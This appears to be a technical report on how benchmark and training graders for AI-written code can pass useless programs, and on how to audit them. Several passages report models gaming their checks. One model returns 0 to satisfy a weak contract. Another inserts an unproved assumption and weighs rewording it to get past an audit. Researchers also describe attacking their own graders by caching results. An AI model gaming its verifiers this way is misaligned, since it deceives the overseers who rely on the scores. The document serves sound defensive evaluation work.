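CodeStory's patch resolved the complaint in the issue and passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff's test tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate while simplification is off. The developers' version raises the error, but CodeStory's creates the invalid point. The benchmark had no must-fail test for this case.

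Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand:

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Could not tell | 51 | 66.2% |

A difference in output was a real error in between 29% and 95% of cases, depending on the unsettled ones. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed every test in the project. If wrong patches are as common among the differing patches that nobody inspected as among the inspected ones, about 11% of all 877 patches are wrong, and the tools' published scores are a little over six points too high.

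The unsettled cases mostly involved behavior that the issue did not mention. For example, users of the plotting library matplotlib couldn't save certain figures to a file. CodeStory's patch cleared a figure's link to its window when saving and left it empty after loading, which is a common way to handle the problem. With the developers' fix, the link still works after loading. The issue doesn't ask for that, so requiring it would test whether the model guessed the developers' design. Of the four correct patches, two differed from the developers' fix because the developers had changed something unrelated, and the other two differed only on inputs that no caller should supply.

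This is far from the 18 out of 18 in *PatchBench*, probably because *PatchBench*'s references contain only the fix and because it compares the outputs of whole programs, mostly on defined file formats. PatchDiff instead tests single functions with model-generated inputs.

Wu and colleagues describe older work on Java bugs in which researchers compared 638 patches with the developers' fixes on randomly generated tests. The researchers caught 274 of the 381 patches that earlier studies had labelled wrong, and found differences in 16 of the 257 labelled correct. On inspection, ten of those 16 patches were wrong and six were false alarms. Wu and colleagues conclude that a grader should record differences in output separately from judgements that a patch is wrong, and keep a category for cases nobody can decide.

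That is sensible advice for research, but a grader that runs unattended has to return a result. It can at least restrict the comparison to inputs the task allows and outputs the task describes. For `total`, that means comparing the number, or whether there was an error, but not the wording of the error message.

### Wrong references and missing ones

Comparing outputs is only as reliable as the reference version. *PatchBench* describes a supposed fix, from a public dataset of vulnerabilities, for a memory overflow in the graphics library Skia. The fix only changed how the fuzzer's bytes were interpreted, so the crashing input no longer triggered the overflow, but the faulty code was still there. With this fix as the reference, a patch that repaired the overflow would score no better than one that didn't. The Linux maintainers' mistaken first fix was a wrong reference of the same kind.

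Checking references takes time. The Maryland researchers examined every one by hand, discarded tasks whose fix missed the cause, and removed unrelated changes from the others. Unrelated changes were the more common problem, and the one that makes a correct patch look wrong.

Tests derived from a reference program can depend on its quirks even when the program is no longer used for grading. According to Wu and colleagues, the developers of SWE-ABS, a project to strengthen SWE-bench's tests, reviewed their new tests and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had some that depended on details of the reference patch. The developers revised or removed these tests before grading anything.

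Newly written software may have no trusted version to compare against, since most people would use that version if it existed. The exceptions are tasks where a new version is useful anyway, such as translating a program, repairing it, or making it faster. People who build benchmarks usually have a model solution, and they can write one for a small task. The model solution can be slow and simple because graders use only its outputs.

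Even a perfect reference program is of little use when a task has many right answers. Suppose a program must assign 30 meetings to rooms so that no two overlap in the same room. A correct program will probably produce a different timetable from the reference, and a comparison would fail it. The grader would instead have to check the timetable for rooms with two meetings at once.

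## Adding short postconditions, and the useless programs each still admits

For a program that schedules 30 meetings, the rule "no room holds two meetings at once" is a postcondition, a statement that must be true of the result. A grader can check it without knowing which timetable the program will produce. But an empty timetable also satisfies the rule, because it has no meetings that could clash. Adding the rule that each meeting appears exactly once, in one of the available rooms, rejects the empty timetable. Any timetable that satisfies both rules completes the task.

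### Postconditions that an empty answer meets

The empty timetable passes for a reason that applies to many tasks: a statement about every item in the output is true when the output has no items. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, had language models turn descriptions of functions into postconditions. Some of their examples have this gap, and one about numbers has a similar one:

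| Task | Postcondition a model wrote | Useless output that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every number that occurs more than once | Each number in the output occurs exactly once in the input | The empty list |
| Replace the spaces in a text | The output contains no spaces | The empty text |
| Wrap a text to a given width | No line is longer than the width | The empty text |
| Choose a starting point for a statistical search | The result is not negative | 0 |

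The last two postconditions caught real bugs in Java libraries from the Apache project, so a postcondition can be worth checking even if a do-nothing program meets it.

Sorting shows how adding conditions removes the useless programs one at a time. Each row of the next table gives a postcondition for a function that sorts numbers, and a wrong program that still meets it:

| Postcondition | A program that survives | Its output on (3, 1, 2) |
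|---|---|---|
| The output has as many items as the input | Copy the input | (3, 1, 2) |
| The output is in increasing order | Return the empty list | |
| In order, with as many items as the input | Return only zeros | (0, 0, 0) |
| In order, as many items, and each one occurs in the input | Repeat the first item | (3, 3, 3) |
| In order, with the same items as the input, each as often | Only a correct sort | (1, 2, 3) |

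*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) uses the condition in the first row as its example of a partial postcondition, and notes that it also accepts a program that sorts the list in the wrong direction. The condition in the last row admits no wrong program, because a collection of numbers has only one arrangement in increasing order. Neither half of that condition is enough alone, since a program that copies its input keeps the same items, and a program that returns the empty list meets the ordering requirement.

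*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a harder task, sorting only the items at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on. Its postcondition requires that the output has the same items as the input, that the other positions don't change, and that the chosen positions are in order. On (9, 1, 4, 2), the answer is (2, 1, 4, 9). Without the first requirement, a program could pass by writing 0 at every chosen position and returning (0, 1, 4, 0).

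A common rule for a pair of functions is that decoding undoes encoding. For a compression program, decompressing the compressed version of any text must return the original text. Two functions that simply return their input pass this rule without making any file smaller, because the rule compares the submitted functions only with each other. If the grader instead uses a trusted decoder for the same format, that decoder will normally fail on text that the submitted encoder merely copied. Without a trusted decoder, the grader can require that a million identical bytes compress to a much smaller file.

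### Which versions of `total` each rule rejects

For `total`, the rule "the result is not negative" excludes nothing, because the type `u64` has no negative values. V3, which always returns 0, meets it, and so does every other version that doesn't abort.

A more promising rule relates three calls. If one list of lines follows another, the total of the combined list should be the sum of the two totals:

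total(*a* followed by *b*) = total(*a*) + total(*b*)

This is a property of addition, but V3 has it too, since 0 = 0 + 0. So does V4, which counts unreadable lines as 0. The rule does reject V5, which stops at the first unreadable line. V5 returns 120 for (120, x5) and 7 for (7), but 120 instead of 127 for the combined list.

Rules about errors remove different versions. "An unreadable line gives an error" rejects V3, V4 and V5 but admits V6, which returns an error for everything. The stronger rule "succeeds exactly when every line is readable and the sum fits" also rejects V6. But it doesn't restrict the number that a successful call returns, so it admits a new version, V7. This is V2, the correct program, with its last line changed from `Ok(sum)` to `Ok(0)`. V7 meets the rule because it still reads every line and adds the amounts to check whether the sum fits.

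| Rule | Wrong versions that meet it |
|---|---|
| Any total returned is not negative | V3, V4, V5, V6, V7 |
| The total of a combined list is the sum of the totals | V3, V4, V6 |
| An unreadable line gives an error | V6, V7 |
| Succeeds exactly when every line is readable and the sum fits | V7 |
| A single line gives its own amount, or an error if unreadable | A program that reads only the first line |
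| The single-line rule and the combined-list rule | None |

V7 breaks the combined-list rule only when the two lists' totals fit separately but their sum does not, because it then returns 0 for each list and an error for the combined one. On ordinary amounts, that rule catches neither V7 nor V3. The single-line rule catches both on any line with a readable amount above 0.

### Two rules that leave only the right program

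The last row of the table needs a proof, which has to cover errors and overflow. Let *M* be the largest `u64`, 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, and call a line readable if it holds a whole number from 0 to *M*. Write *x* ⊕ *y* for *x* + *y* when both are numbers and their sum is at most *M*. In every other case, *x* ⊕ *y* is an error. Suppose a program *f* obeys two rules:

1. On a list with one line, *f* returns the line's amount if the line is readable, and an error if it is not.
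2. For any lists *a* and *b*, *f*(*a* followed by *b*) = *f*(*a*) ⊕ *f*(*b*).

Then *f* is correct on every list. It returns the sum if every line is readable and the sum is at most *M*, and an error otherwise. The proof is by induction on the number of lines.

**The empty list.** The empty list followed by itself is empty, so rule 2 gives *f*(()) = *f*(()) ⊕ *f*(()). Only 0 and an error satisfy this equation. If *f*(()) were an error, rule 2 would make *f* return an error on the list (5), because (5) is the empty list followed by (5). But rule 1 requires 5 there, so *f*(()) = 0.

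**One more line.** Suppose *f* is right on every list of *n* lines. Take a list of *n* + 1 lines and split it into its first *n* lines, *a*, and its last line, *l*. By rule 2, the answer is *f*(*a*) ⊕ *f*(*l*). There are three cases:

- Every line is readable and the whole sum is at most *M*. The sum of *a* can't be larger than the whole sum, so it also fits. By assumption *f*(*a*) is that sum, by rule 1 *f*(*l*) is the last amount, and ⊕ adds them.
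- Some line is unreadable. If it is in *a*, then *f*(*a*) is an error by assumption. If it is *l*, then *f*(*l*) is an error by rule 1. Either way, ⊕ gives an error.
- Every line is readable but the whole sum is larger than *M*. If the sum of *a* is already too large, *f*(*a*) is an error by assumption. If not, *f*(*a*) and *f*(*l*) are numbers whose sum exceeds *M*, so ⊕ gives an error.

This covers every list, so all programs that obey the two rules agree with V2 except in the wording of their error messages. The proof assumes that *f* returns on every list and gives the same answer each time. Panic-freedom and termination guarantee that it returns, so the generic checks are still needed.

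The first case also uses the fact that amounts are never negative. Suppose the task allowed refunds, and *M* were the largest value of a signed type. The list (*M*, 1, −1) totals *M*. If the list is split after the second line, rule 2 requires an error, because *M* + 1 overflows. If it is split after the first line, rule 2 requires *M*. No program could obey both rules, so a grader using them would fail every submission, even correct ones.

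### Checking a rule by random testing or by proof

Random testing generates inputs, runs the program and evaluates the rule on what comes back. For rule 2, this takes a few lines:

```rust
fn add(x: Option<u64>, y: Option<u64>) -> Option<u64> {
    x?.checked_add(y?)      // None if either is missing or the sum overflows
}

for (a, b) in &pairs {
    let joined = [&a[..], &b[..]].concat();
    assert_eq!(total(&joined).ok(), add(total(a).ok(), total(b).ok()));
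}
```

The grader needs neither a trusted program nor an expected output here. Each check runs `total` three times, which takes microseconds on short lists. For Rule 1, the grader must also decide which lines are readable. If it uses Rust's `parse`, "+7" counts as readable but a 7 with a space before it does not, and the task should define readable lines the same way.

Most of the work in random testing goes into the generator. It must produce both readable and unreadable lists, as in differential testing, or V6 will pass both rules. The amounts must also be large enough. If every amount is below a million, a list needs more than 18 trillion lines to overflow, so rule 2 would never catch V7.

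A prover covers every allowed input and needs no generator, but it needs the rule in a formal language and usually some help with the proof. To prove V2 correct, someone has to supply a loop invariant, such as "`sum` is the total of the lines read so far". Rules that involve several calls take more work. Endres and colleagues give the example of a stack, where pushing 5 and then popping should return 5. Expressing that as a postcondition of either function alone requires extra variables that exist only for the proof. The correct result of `total` is easier to define, as 0 for the empty list and otherwise the first amount plus the total of the rest.

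In published projects, the proofs usually take three to ten lines per line of code, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026). Models now write many of these proofs, but their success varies. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the loop invariants and other proof hints from correct programs and asked a 35-billion-parameter model to restore them. Some of the programs came from *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that pairs each of 500 real issues in Python projects with a formal specification. On held-out tasks from that benchmark, the model's success rate rose from 3.1% before special training to 68.8% after.

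A failed proof is also harder to interpret than a failed test, which comes with an input that anyone can rerun. A prover may fail because the program is wrong, an invariant is missing, or time ran out. Ma and colleagues allow 30 seconds for each check in Dafny and 90 seconds in Nagini, a verifier for Python, and count a timeout as a failure. To measure how far the difficulty of proof can distort a grade, Yang and colleagues had experts write formal specifications for 164 small Python problems, then asked models to prove that each specification accepts known correct outputs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, proved every case for only 50 of the 164.

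For a grader that runs unattended, random testing is the better default. Proof is worth the effort when the rule depends on rare inputs, as in the overflow case, or when a formal specification already exists.

### Looking for one result that is not the default

Some rules hold because the program never does the thing they describe. "If `total` returns a number, it is the right number" is true of V6, which never returns a number. A reachability check, also known as a cover check, detects this. Instead of looking for an input that breaks a rule, the tool looks for an input that produces a particular kind of result. In Kani, the check for `total` is one line:

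```rust
let result = total(&lines);
kani::cover!(matches!(result, Ok(n) if n > 0));   // some total above 0?
```

V3, V6 and V7 fail because no list makes them return a total above 0. Writing this check, unlike writing a test, doesn't require working out which list should produce which total. A program that always returns 1 passes, but adding two checks, that some list gives a total of exactly 1 and that another gives exactly 2, rejects every program that always returns the same total. V4 and V5 pass both of these checks, as does a program that returns the number of lines, so a cover check can supplement a rule but can't replace it.

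The check usually takes little compute, since a solver can stop at the first example it finds, and a random tester only has to count its non-default results. Finding no example is conclusive only if the tool covered all inputs. If a random tester produces only unreadable lines, V2 will never return a total either. If the grader has a correct program, it should run the cover check on that program first to make sure the inputs can pass it.

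The same check, applied to the conditions around a program, exposes a precondition that no input satisfies and an assertion that can't fail because it sits in a branch that never runs. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) trains models to insert assertions into programs and guards against unreachable ones by requiring the reference program to reach every assertion. Each assertion must also reject a minimum share of faulty versions of the program, counting only versions whose fault comes before the assertion and whose runs reach it.

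### A model that learned to return 0

A weak postcondition matters more in training than when grading a single program, because the model has many chances to find a useless program that satisfies it. Tan's MIT thesis (May 2026) describes a case in Dafny. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received a programming task described in words, a contract (preconditions and postconditions) and an empty function body to fill in. The tasks came from Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark, with 618 for training and 265 held out.

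For each training task, the model wrote eight programs. A program that compiled and met its contract earned a reward of 1, one that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1, and the rest earned nothing. A separate check gave no reward to programs that altered the contract or switched verification off. Over about 200,000 calls to the verifier, the average reward on the held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Given the partial credit, this implies that between 53% and 58% of the held-out programs verified at the peak.

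Tan then read the outputs. In a task named Cowbell Packing, the contract's only requirement for the result was `result >= 0`, and the model's whole program was `result := 0`. The program left the contract intact and used no forbidden statement, so it earned its reward under the rules of the exercise, even though it did not solve the packing problem.

Another task was to compute the area of a farm that remains after some of it is set aside for paths. The contract defined a helper function with the right formula and required the result to equal the helper's value, so the model called the helper. Tan groups this with the first case as specification hacking, but the two differ for a grader because the farm program returns the right area and so is not useless. The task is still a poor training exercise, since the model didn't have to work out the formula.

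Tan examined the logged outputs for five held-out tasks, so it's unclear how many of the verified programs were hollow. Verified programs did become short and stop changing as training went on, which may be a sign of hollowness. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark for how faithful their contracts were, how much they leaked, and how hard the tasks were. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the collection used in the first run. It also dropped tasks it considered trivial, so the number removed is not a count of weak contracts.

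On the filtered tasks, the same 7-billion-parameter model's held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. A larger model, given up to four attempts per task and shown the verifier's error messages after each failure, went from solving 5.4% of held-out tasks to solving 31.1%. Much of the first run's apparent progress may have come from its tasks, though the filtered set was also harder by design.

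### Auditing whether the specification changed

In October 2026, Ma and colleagues from UC Berkeley and AWS reported on an agent trained with a stricter check. The agent writes both the code and the proof for a fixed specification. It has up to 20 turns with a live verifier, during which it can read the verifier's messages, run its program, and revise before submitting.

An audit runs on every submission and overrides the verifier. One part extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, clause by clause. A submission may reformat or reorder the clauses, but it fails if it weakens a postcondition, strengthens a precondition or drops a clause. The other part looks for statements that make the verifier accept something unproved, such as an assumption or a lemma without a proof. A program that verifies only because it changed the specification scores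 lower than an honest but unfinished proof, and one that assumes what it should prove scores lower still.

With this reward, the 35-billion-parameter model solved more of the held-out coding tasks, counting only programs that passed both the verifier and the audit. On DafnyBench, its success rate started at 66.1% and reached 93.5%. On *SWE-Proof*, it started at 56.3%, and by the end the model solved every task. By the end, the model had stopped trying those routes, and the audit rejected almost no submissions on DafnyBench and 0.4% on *SWE-Proof*. But one logged episode shows why the audit stayed in place. The model worked out that the specification was impossible to satisfy and inserted an assumption, and the verifier accepted the program. After the audit rejected it, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get through.

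The audit would pass the program `result := 0` for Cowbell Packing, because the program changes no clause and assumes nothing. Catching it requires measuring how much the original specification excludes. *SWE-Proof* measures this with mutants, which are copies of the reference program that each contain a small change. Its specifications rejected about 99% of roughly 25,000 mutants, and 1,996 of the 2,133 sets of specifications it could test this way rejected every mutant. Some surviving mutants are harmless because they change a value that the specification leaves open on purpose. A specification that rejected those too would accept only one way of writing the answer.

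Even a strong specification covers only the program it is attached to. In *SWE-Proof*, that program is a Python model of the behaviour the issue calls for, separate from the project's own code. When Ma and colleagues also asked the agent to repair the project, it produced a verified model in up to 89.9% of held-out cases, but its repair passed the project's withheld tests in at most 72.5%.

### How often model-written postconditions reject faulty code

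If writing strong rules is the bottleneck, a grader might have a language model write them from the task description. Endres and colleagues tested this in 2023 with models of the time on 164 short Python problems. They counted a postcondition as correct if the reference program satisfied it on every test input, and measured its strength as the share of faulty programs that violated it on at least one test input. The faulty programs were wrong solutions by GPT-3.5, with a median of 55 per problem.

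When GPT-4 tried to describe everything a function should do, 63% of its postconditions were correct, and the correct ones rejected 85% of the faulty programs on average. When the prompt asked for a simple postcondition about one aspect of the function, 77% were correct but rejected only 52%. The researchers sorted 900 of the simple ones by kind. The last column below counts only faults that GPT-3.5 made while trying to solve the problem, and leaves out those it inserted on request:

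| Kind | Example | How often it appears | Faulty programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | The result is an integer | 47.4% | 14% |
| Bound | The result is at least 0 | 30.8% | 23% |
| Property of a collection | The output is longer than the input | 27.0% | 45% |
| Condition | If the text has no "A", the result is false | 12.7% | 58% |
| Equality | The first item is twice the input | 17.5% | 82% |

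The kind that appears most often is the weakest. A correct type is something `Ok(0)` already has, and in Rust the compiler guarantees it.

The researchers also tested postconditions from GPT-4 and the open model StarChat on 525 real bugs from Java projects. The postconditions caught 64 of them, or 12%. Most of the bugs that they missed and a rival tool caught involved an unexpected or missing exception. The postconditions described only normal results, so they couldn't express "an unreadable line gives an error".

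Newer models do better on harder code, but the gap remains. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, collected 420 functions from 121 open-source Python and Java projects, with about 24 mutants each. They kept only mutants that failed the project's tests. The table gives the share of functions for which a model wrote a correct postcondition, and the share for which it wrote one that was correct and also rejected every mutant:

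| Model | Correct, one attempt | Correct and rejects every mutant, one attempt | Correct, best of five | Correct and rejects every mutant, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 80.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 82.2% | 29.2% |

Claude wrote more correct postconditions and GPT-5 wrote stronger ones, so a grader that counted only correctness would pick the model with the weaker postconditions. Rejecting every mutant is a demanding standard, and a postcondition that misses one mutant in 24 may still catch most useless programs. But Zhang and Zhai read 50 cases in which a correct postcondition missed a mutant, and 78% were due to weak statements about the return value, such as its type, a rough range or a special case. Over a third of the 50 involved only a number or a similarly simple value.

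A correctness score alone can't show that a postcondition admits useless programs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that the postcondition "true" scores a perfect 1.0 for correctness, so it adds a second score for rejecting altered outputs. Yang and colleagues likewise test each model-written specification on right outputs and on ten wrong ones per problem. Only 28% of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's specifications passed, and 1% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. These figures include two kinds of error, because a good specification fails if the model can't complete the proofs for the right outputs, and a weak one can pass if the model fails to prove that it accepts a wrong output.

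Ordinary tests can also expose a weak contract. When Dafny checks code that calls a method, it uses the method's contract and ignores its body, so a test asserting that `total` returns 162 for (120, 35, 7) verifies only if the contract implies that result. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) relied on this for 110 programs. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several contracts for the same method in different attempts. The method met all of them, including one that was far too weak, and the tests showed which were wrong.

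Rules about errors are the hardest to get from a model, because task descriptions often leave them out. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the description and signature of each task and asked it to write rules for testing solutions. Tests based on those rules caught 47% of the bugs that tests based on hand-written rules caught. The model restated the behaviour in the description, while most of the hand-written rules' advantage came from edge cases and errors that the description didn't mention. Testing for some of these may be unfair to a program whose writer saw the same description. For `total`, though, "an unreadable line gives an error" is the rule that rejects V3, V4 and V5, so whoever sets the task should state it.

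## Testing the grader with programs known to be useless

A grader that combines tests, a reference program and a few postconditions can still pass a useless program on some of its tasks. Reading every task to find these weaknesses is slow, and they are easy to overlook. It takes less work to write programs that are certainly wrong, submit them to the grader, and look at the tasks where one passes.

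### The procedure

For each task, the audit has five steps:

1. Run the grader on a correct program, which must pass.
2. Generate do-nothing programs from the function's return type, as in the table below.
3. Run the grader on each of them, and flag the task if any passes.
4. Wrap the correct program so that it discards every error and returns a default value instead. Run the grader on this version, and flag the task if it passes.
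5. Have a person read the flagged tasks.

| The function returns | Do-nothing programs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An empty body |
| Yes or no | Always "false"; always "true" |
| A number | Always 0; always 1 |
| Text | The empty text; the text "A" |
| A list | The empty list |
| An object | Null, the value that stands for no object |
| A value or an error | Any of the above; always an error |

For `total`, three variants are enough to start with:

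```rust
fn total(_: &[&str]) -> Result<u64, String> { Ok(0) }

fn total(_: &[&str]) -> Result<u64, String> { Err("failed".into()) }

fn total(lines: &[&str]) -> Result<u64, String> {
    Ok(correct::total(lines).unwrap_or(0))
}
```

The first two are V3 and V6. The third gives the same result as the correct program on every list that has a total, so it passes whenever the grader has no must-fail test.

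A benchmark of 500 tasks with three variants each needs 1,500 grader runs. At 20 seconds a run, that takes a little over eight hours on one machine, or about half an hour on sixteen. Step 1 adds another 500 runs. Manual review is necessary only when a useless program passes.

A rejection is informative only if it happens for the right reason. A do-nothing program with a typing mistake doesn't compile, so even the weakest grader rejects it. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a networked game engine, therefore requires the unfinished starting project to compile and then fail on the behaviour that the benchmark's builders removed. A failure caused only by a broken test set-up doesn't count.

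When the task is to change an existing program, the do-nothing submission is the unchanged program. When the task is to fix a crash, the counterpart of the wrapped solution is the old program with an early return added just before the point where it crashed.

### Emptying functions in Java projects

The audit adapts mutation testing, a technique from the 1970s that judges a test suite by running it on mutants, which are slightly altered copies of a program. Mutants were also used to measure *SWE-Proof*'s specifications. Mutation testing is slow because a large program can be changed in many small ways, and some of those changes don't affect what the program does.

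*Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) proposed extreme mutation, which removes the whole body of one function at a time. If the function returns a number, a yes/no value or text, the method makes two versions with different fixed results. The paper's example is a small Java class that stores a number, starting at 0, and has two functions, `add` and `isEven`. The only test adds 6 and requires `isEven` to return "true". The test runs every line of the class, but it still passes if `add` is empty, because 0 is even too.

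A function like `add` is pseudo-tested if the tests run it but none of them fails when its logic is removed. In 14 open-source Java projects, the average share of pseudo-tested functions was 11.41% where the tests examined single functions or classes, and 35.48% where they ran the whole system and checked the end result, as graders often do. The second average is unreliable, though, because the projects behind it ranged from 6% to 71%.

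Two years later, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment on 21 Java projects in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*. They analysed 28,808 functions that the tests ran, and could empty 2,540 of them (9%) without any test failing. The share ranged from 1% to 46% per project. It was highest in scifio, a library for scientific image formats, where most of the cases came from one class that writes optional details into medical images. No test checked those details.

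One of their examples comes from Apache Commons IO, where a "tee" stream copies whatever it receives to two other streams. The test looked roughly like this:

```java
tee.write(data);
assertArrayEquals(first.toByteArray(), second.toByteArray());
```

The test compares the two copies only with each other. If `write` does nothing, both copies are empty, so they are equal. The rule that decompression must undo compression has the same gap. The researchers fixed the test by writing the data directly to a third stream and comparing both copies with that. The project's developers accepted the fix.

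Another example is a test that was meant to check for an error but passed without one. A list iterator in Apache Commons Collections should raise an error when a caller tries to add an item. The test called `add` inside a block that caught any exception, and then ended. When the body of `add` was removed, it raised no exception and the test still passed. The fix was to add a line, after the call, that fails the test if execution reaches it.

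An auditor should flag a task if any emptied version of the function passes the grader. This rule is stricter than the one in extreme mutation, which calls a function pseudo-tested only if all its emptied versions pass. If the tests of `total` all expect 0, the version that returns `Ok(1)` fails, so extreme mutation would count the function as tested, even though the version that returns `Ok(0)` would get full marks.

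### How many flags deserve a fix

Vera-Pérez and colleagues also asked the lead developers of three projects about a sample of 101 pseudo-tested functions. The developers thought 30 of them worth more testing:

| Project | Functions discussed | Worth more testing |
|---|---|---|
| authzforce | 13 | 6 |
| sat4j-core | 35 | 8 |
| spoon | 53 | 16 |

They dismissed functions that format debugging messages, tool-generated code, and functions too simple to need a test. They wanted better tests for core features and for functions that check whether input is acceptable. Betka and Wagner (2021), in *Extreme mutation testing in practice*, found a similar mixture in software for the semiconductor industry. Of 25 pseudo-tested functions they examined, eight had tests that checked no result, three had incomplete tests, and 14 did something incidental, such as logging.

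A flag is therefore a reason to look at a task, not proof of a defect. The 30% probably understates how often a flagged grading task has a real problem, because it describes functions in large programs. In a grading task, the emptied function is usually the one the model had to write, rather than a minor one such as a logging helper.

Some flags will still be harmless. If a function has no way to fail on the allowed inputs, the wrapped version in step 4 is a correct program and should pass. For other tasks, doing nothing is the right result. The discussions of the 101 functions took 3 hours and 21 minutes, or about two minutes each, though with developers who knew the code well. At that rate, a person could read 25 flagged tasks in less than an hour.

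Betka and Wagner interviewed two developers, who said they would most likely fix a weak test while writing it but would probably leave it alone if a separate quality team reported it later. Speed therefore matters. On a suite of 11,424 tests that normally finishes in 12 seconds, extreme mutation took 13 minutes, while ordinary mutation testing took 37 minutes with its default changes and just over four hours with all available changes. Auditing a single new task takes only a few grader runs, so its writer can do it before adding the task to the benchmark.

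### Agents that do nothing

The same test works on benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps. τ-bench has an agent do customer service for an airline or a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a database, and the grader mainly compares the final database with the expected one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, so it must have failed some that it would have passed with empty responses. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025), a talk by one of Zhu's co-authors, reports that the do-nothing agent also beats OpenAI's o3-mini.

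An agent that does nothing passes only the tasks in which the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The database should stay unchanged in these tasks, so the grader is correct about the database, but it can't distinguish an agent that looked up the ticket, applied the rule and refused from one that never read the message. The grader could also check the reply, or the test could pair each impossible request with a nearly identical possible one and give credit only for getting both right.

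*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a separate probe of the retail tasks, done by replaying recorded runs without calling a model. An empty run passed 5 of the 115 tasks because those five call for no database change and no answer, which left the grader nothing to check. When the probe corrupted one database change in a successful run, the grader detected the error and gave the run 0.

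Other benchmarks have cruder versions of the problem. Zhu and colleagues report that in WebArena, where agents use websites, the language model that grades some answers accepts an empty reply when the expected answer is "N/A". *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a WildClawBench task that asks for a chapter summary. An agent read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the submission as invalid, but the scoring code gave it a perfect score. Testing the grader with a single do-nothing submission would have exposed the fault before any model ran.

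### Checks that only a working program passes

Benchmark builders can also design their checks with useless programs in mind. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) did this in *Multi-step SWE* for 69 long programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which an agent keeps building on its own code. One task is to write a Lua interpreter and then update it from Lua 5.1 to 5.5.

An interpreter might ignore errors in the programs it runs. Lua test programs check their own results with `assert`, which stops the program if a condition is false. An interpreter whose `assert` never fails would run all of these programs to the end and appear to pass. The grader therefore includes Lua programs that must stop with an error. These must-fail tests catch the same fault in an interpreter that the unreadable line catches in `total`.

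A second task is to compute the layout of web pages. Most elements have the value `display: block`, so a program that gives every element this value would usually get that property right. The grader credits an element only if all of its layout values are correct, and a program that gives the same answer for every element can't do that.

Each new step also includes test cases that the previous step's code fails, so an agent that leaves the code unchanged gets no credit. In tasks that upgrade a web application to a newer version of the Rails framework, the grader reads the version from the running application instead of the configuration file, because editing one line of that file would otherwise look like progress.

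Zeng and colleagues then attacked their own graders. In the Rails task, they passed the check for outdated code by switching off the warnings about it. In a task to speed up the cryptography library BoringSSL, they stored results and returned them when an input was repeated. This made one function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the legitimate solution. After each successful attack, they added a check and confirmed that it blocked the attack but still accepted the correct solution. The BoringSSL grader now changes the inputs on every timed call.

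The strongest of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not completed by any model. Strict graders could produce such low scores, but so could graders that reject good work. Better evidence that the graders are sound is that every step has a reference solution and that expert engineers reviewed each task twice.

A system can run part of the audit automatically while it writes a grader. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes a grader for a task before anyone has attempted it. The system then runs the grader on material known to be wrong, such as the task's starting state. If the grader accepts it, the agent has one chance to write a better one.

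One of their examples shows how a reasonable-looking grader can pass a do-nothing program. The task is to locate damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals, and the starting files include a placeholder that returns the centre of the plate for any input. One agent's grader ran each submission on signals from an undamaged plate and checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. The grader that *Veritas* produced altered the signals to imitate damage at three points, each 5.7 cm from the centre, and required each answer to be within 3 cm of the imitated damage. It rejected the placeholder and accepted the real solution.

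### Fuzzing a grader with wrong answers

Do-nothing programs are the simplest wrong submissions. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generates many other kinds to test the graders that reward models during training. The method starts from tasks with known answers and alters correct outputs to make them wrong. Some altered programs hard-code the expected outputs of the visible tests, and others print the expected text without returning it, loop forever or fail on rare inputs. Ray gives every output to two graders, a loose one with bugs and a stricter one, and records where they disagree.

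| Type of output | Wrong outputs per run | Loose grader accepts | Strict grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to maths problems | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Requests to outside tools | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Small programs | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

These rates show that the method finds bugs in graders and which repairs matter. They don't measure how lenient real graders are, because Ray put the bugs into the loose graders on purpose. Refusing to count printed text as an answer reduced the number of wrong programs accepted from 55 to 26 out of 100, and adding hidden tests reduced it to 0. Ray cautions that a rate of zero applies only to the generated cases.

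A second experiment used 20 programs in the style of a common coding benchmark, 16 of them wrong. A grader that used visible tests and printed text accepted all 16 wrong programs. A grader with hidden tests rejected those 16 and accepted the four correct ones.

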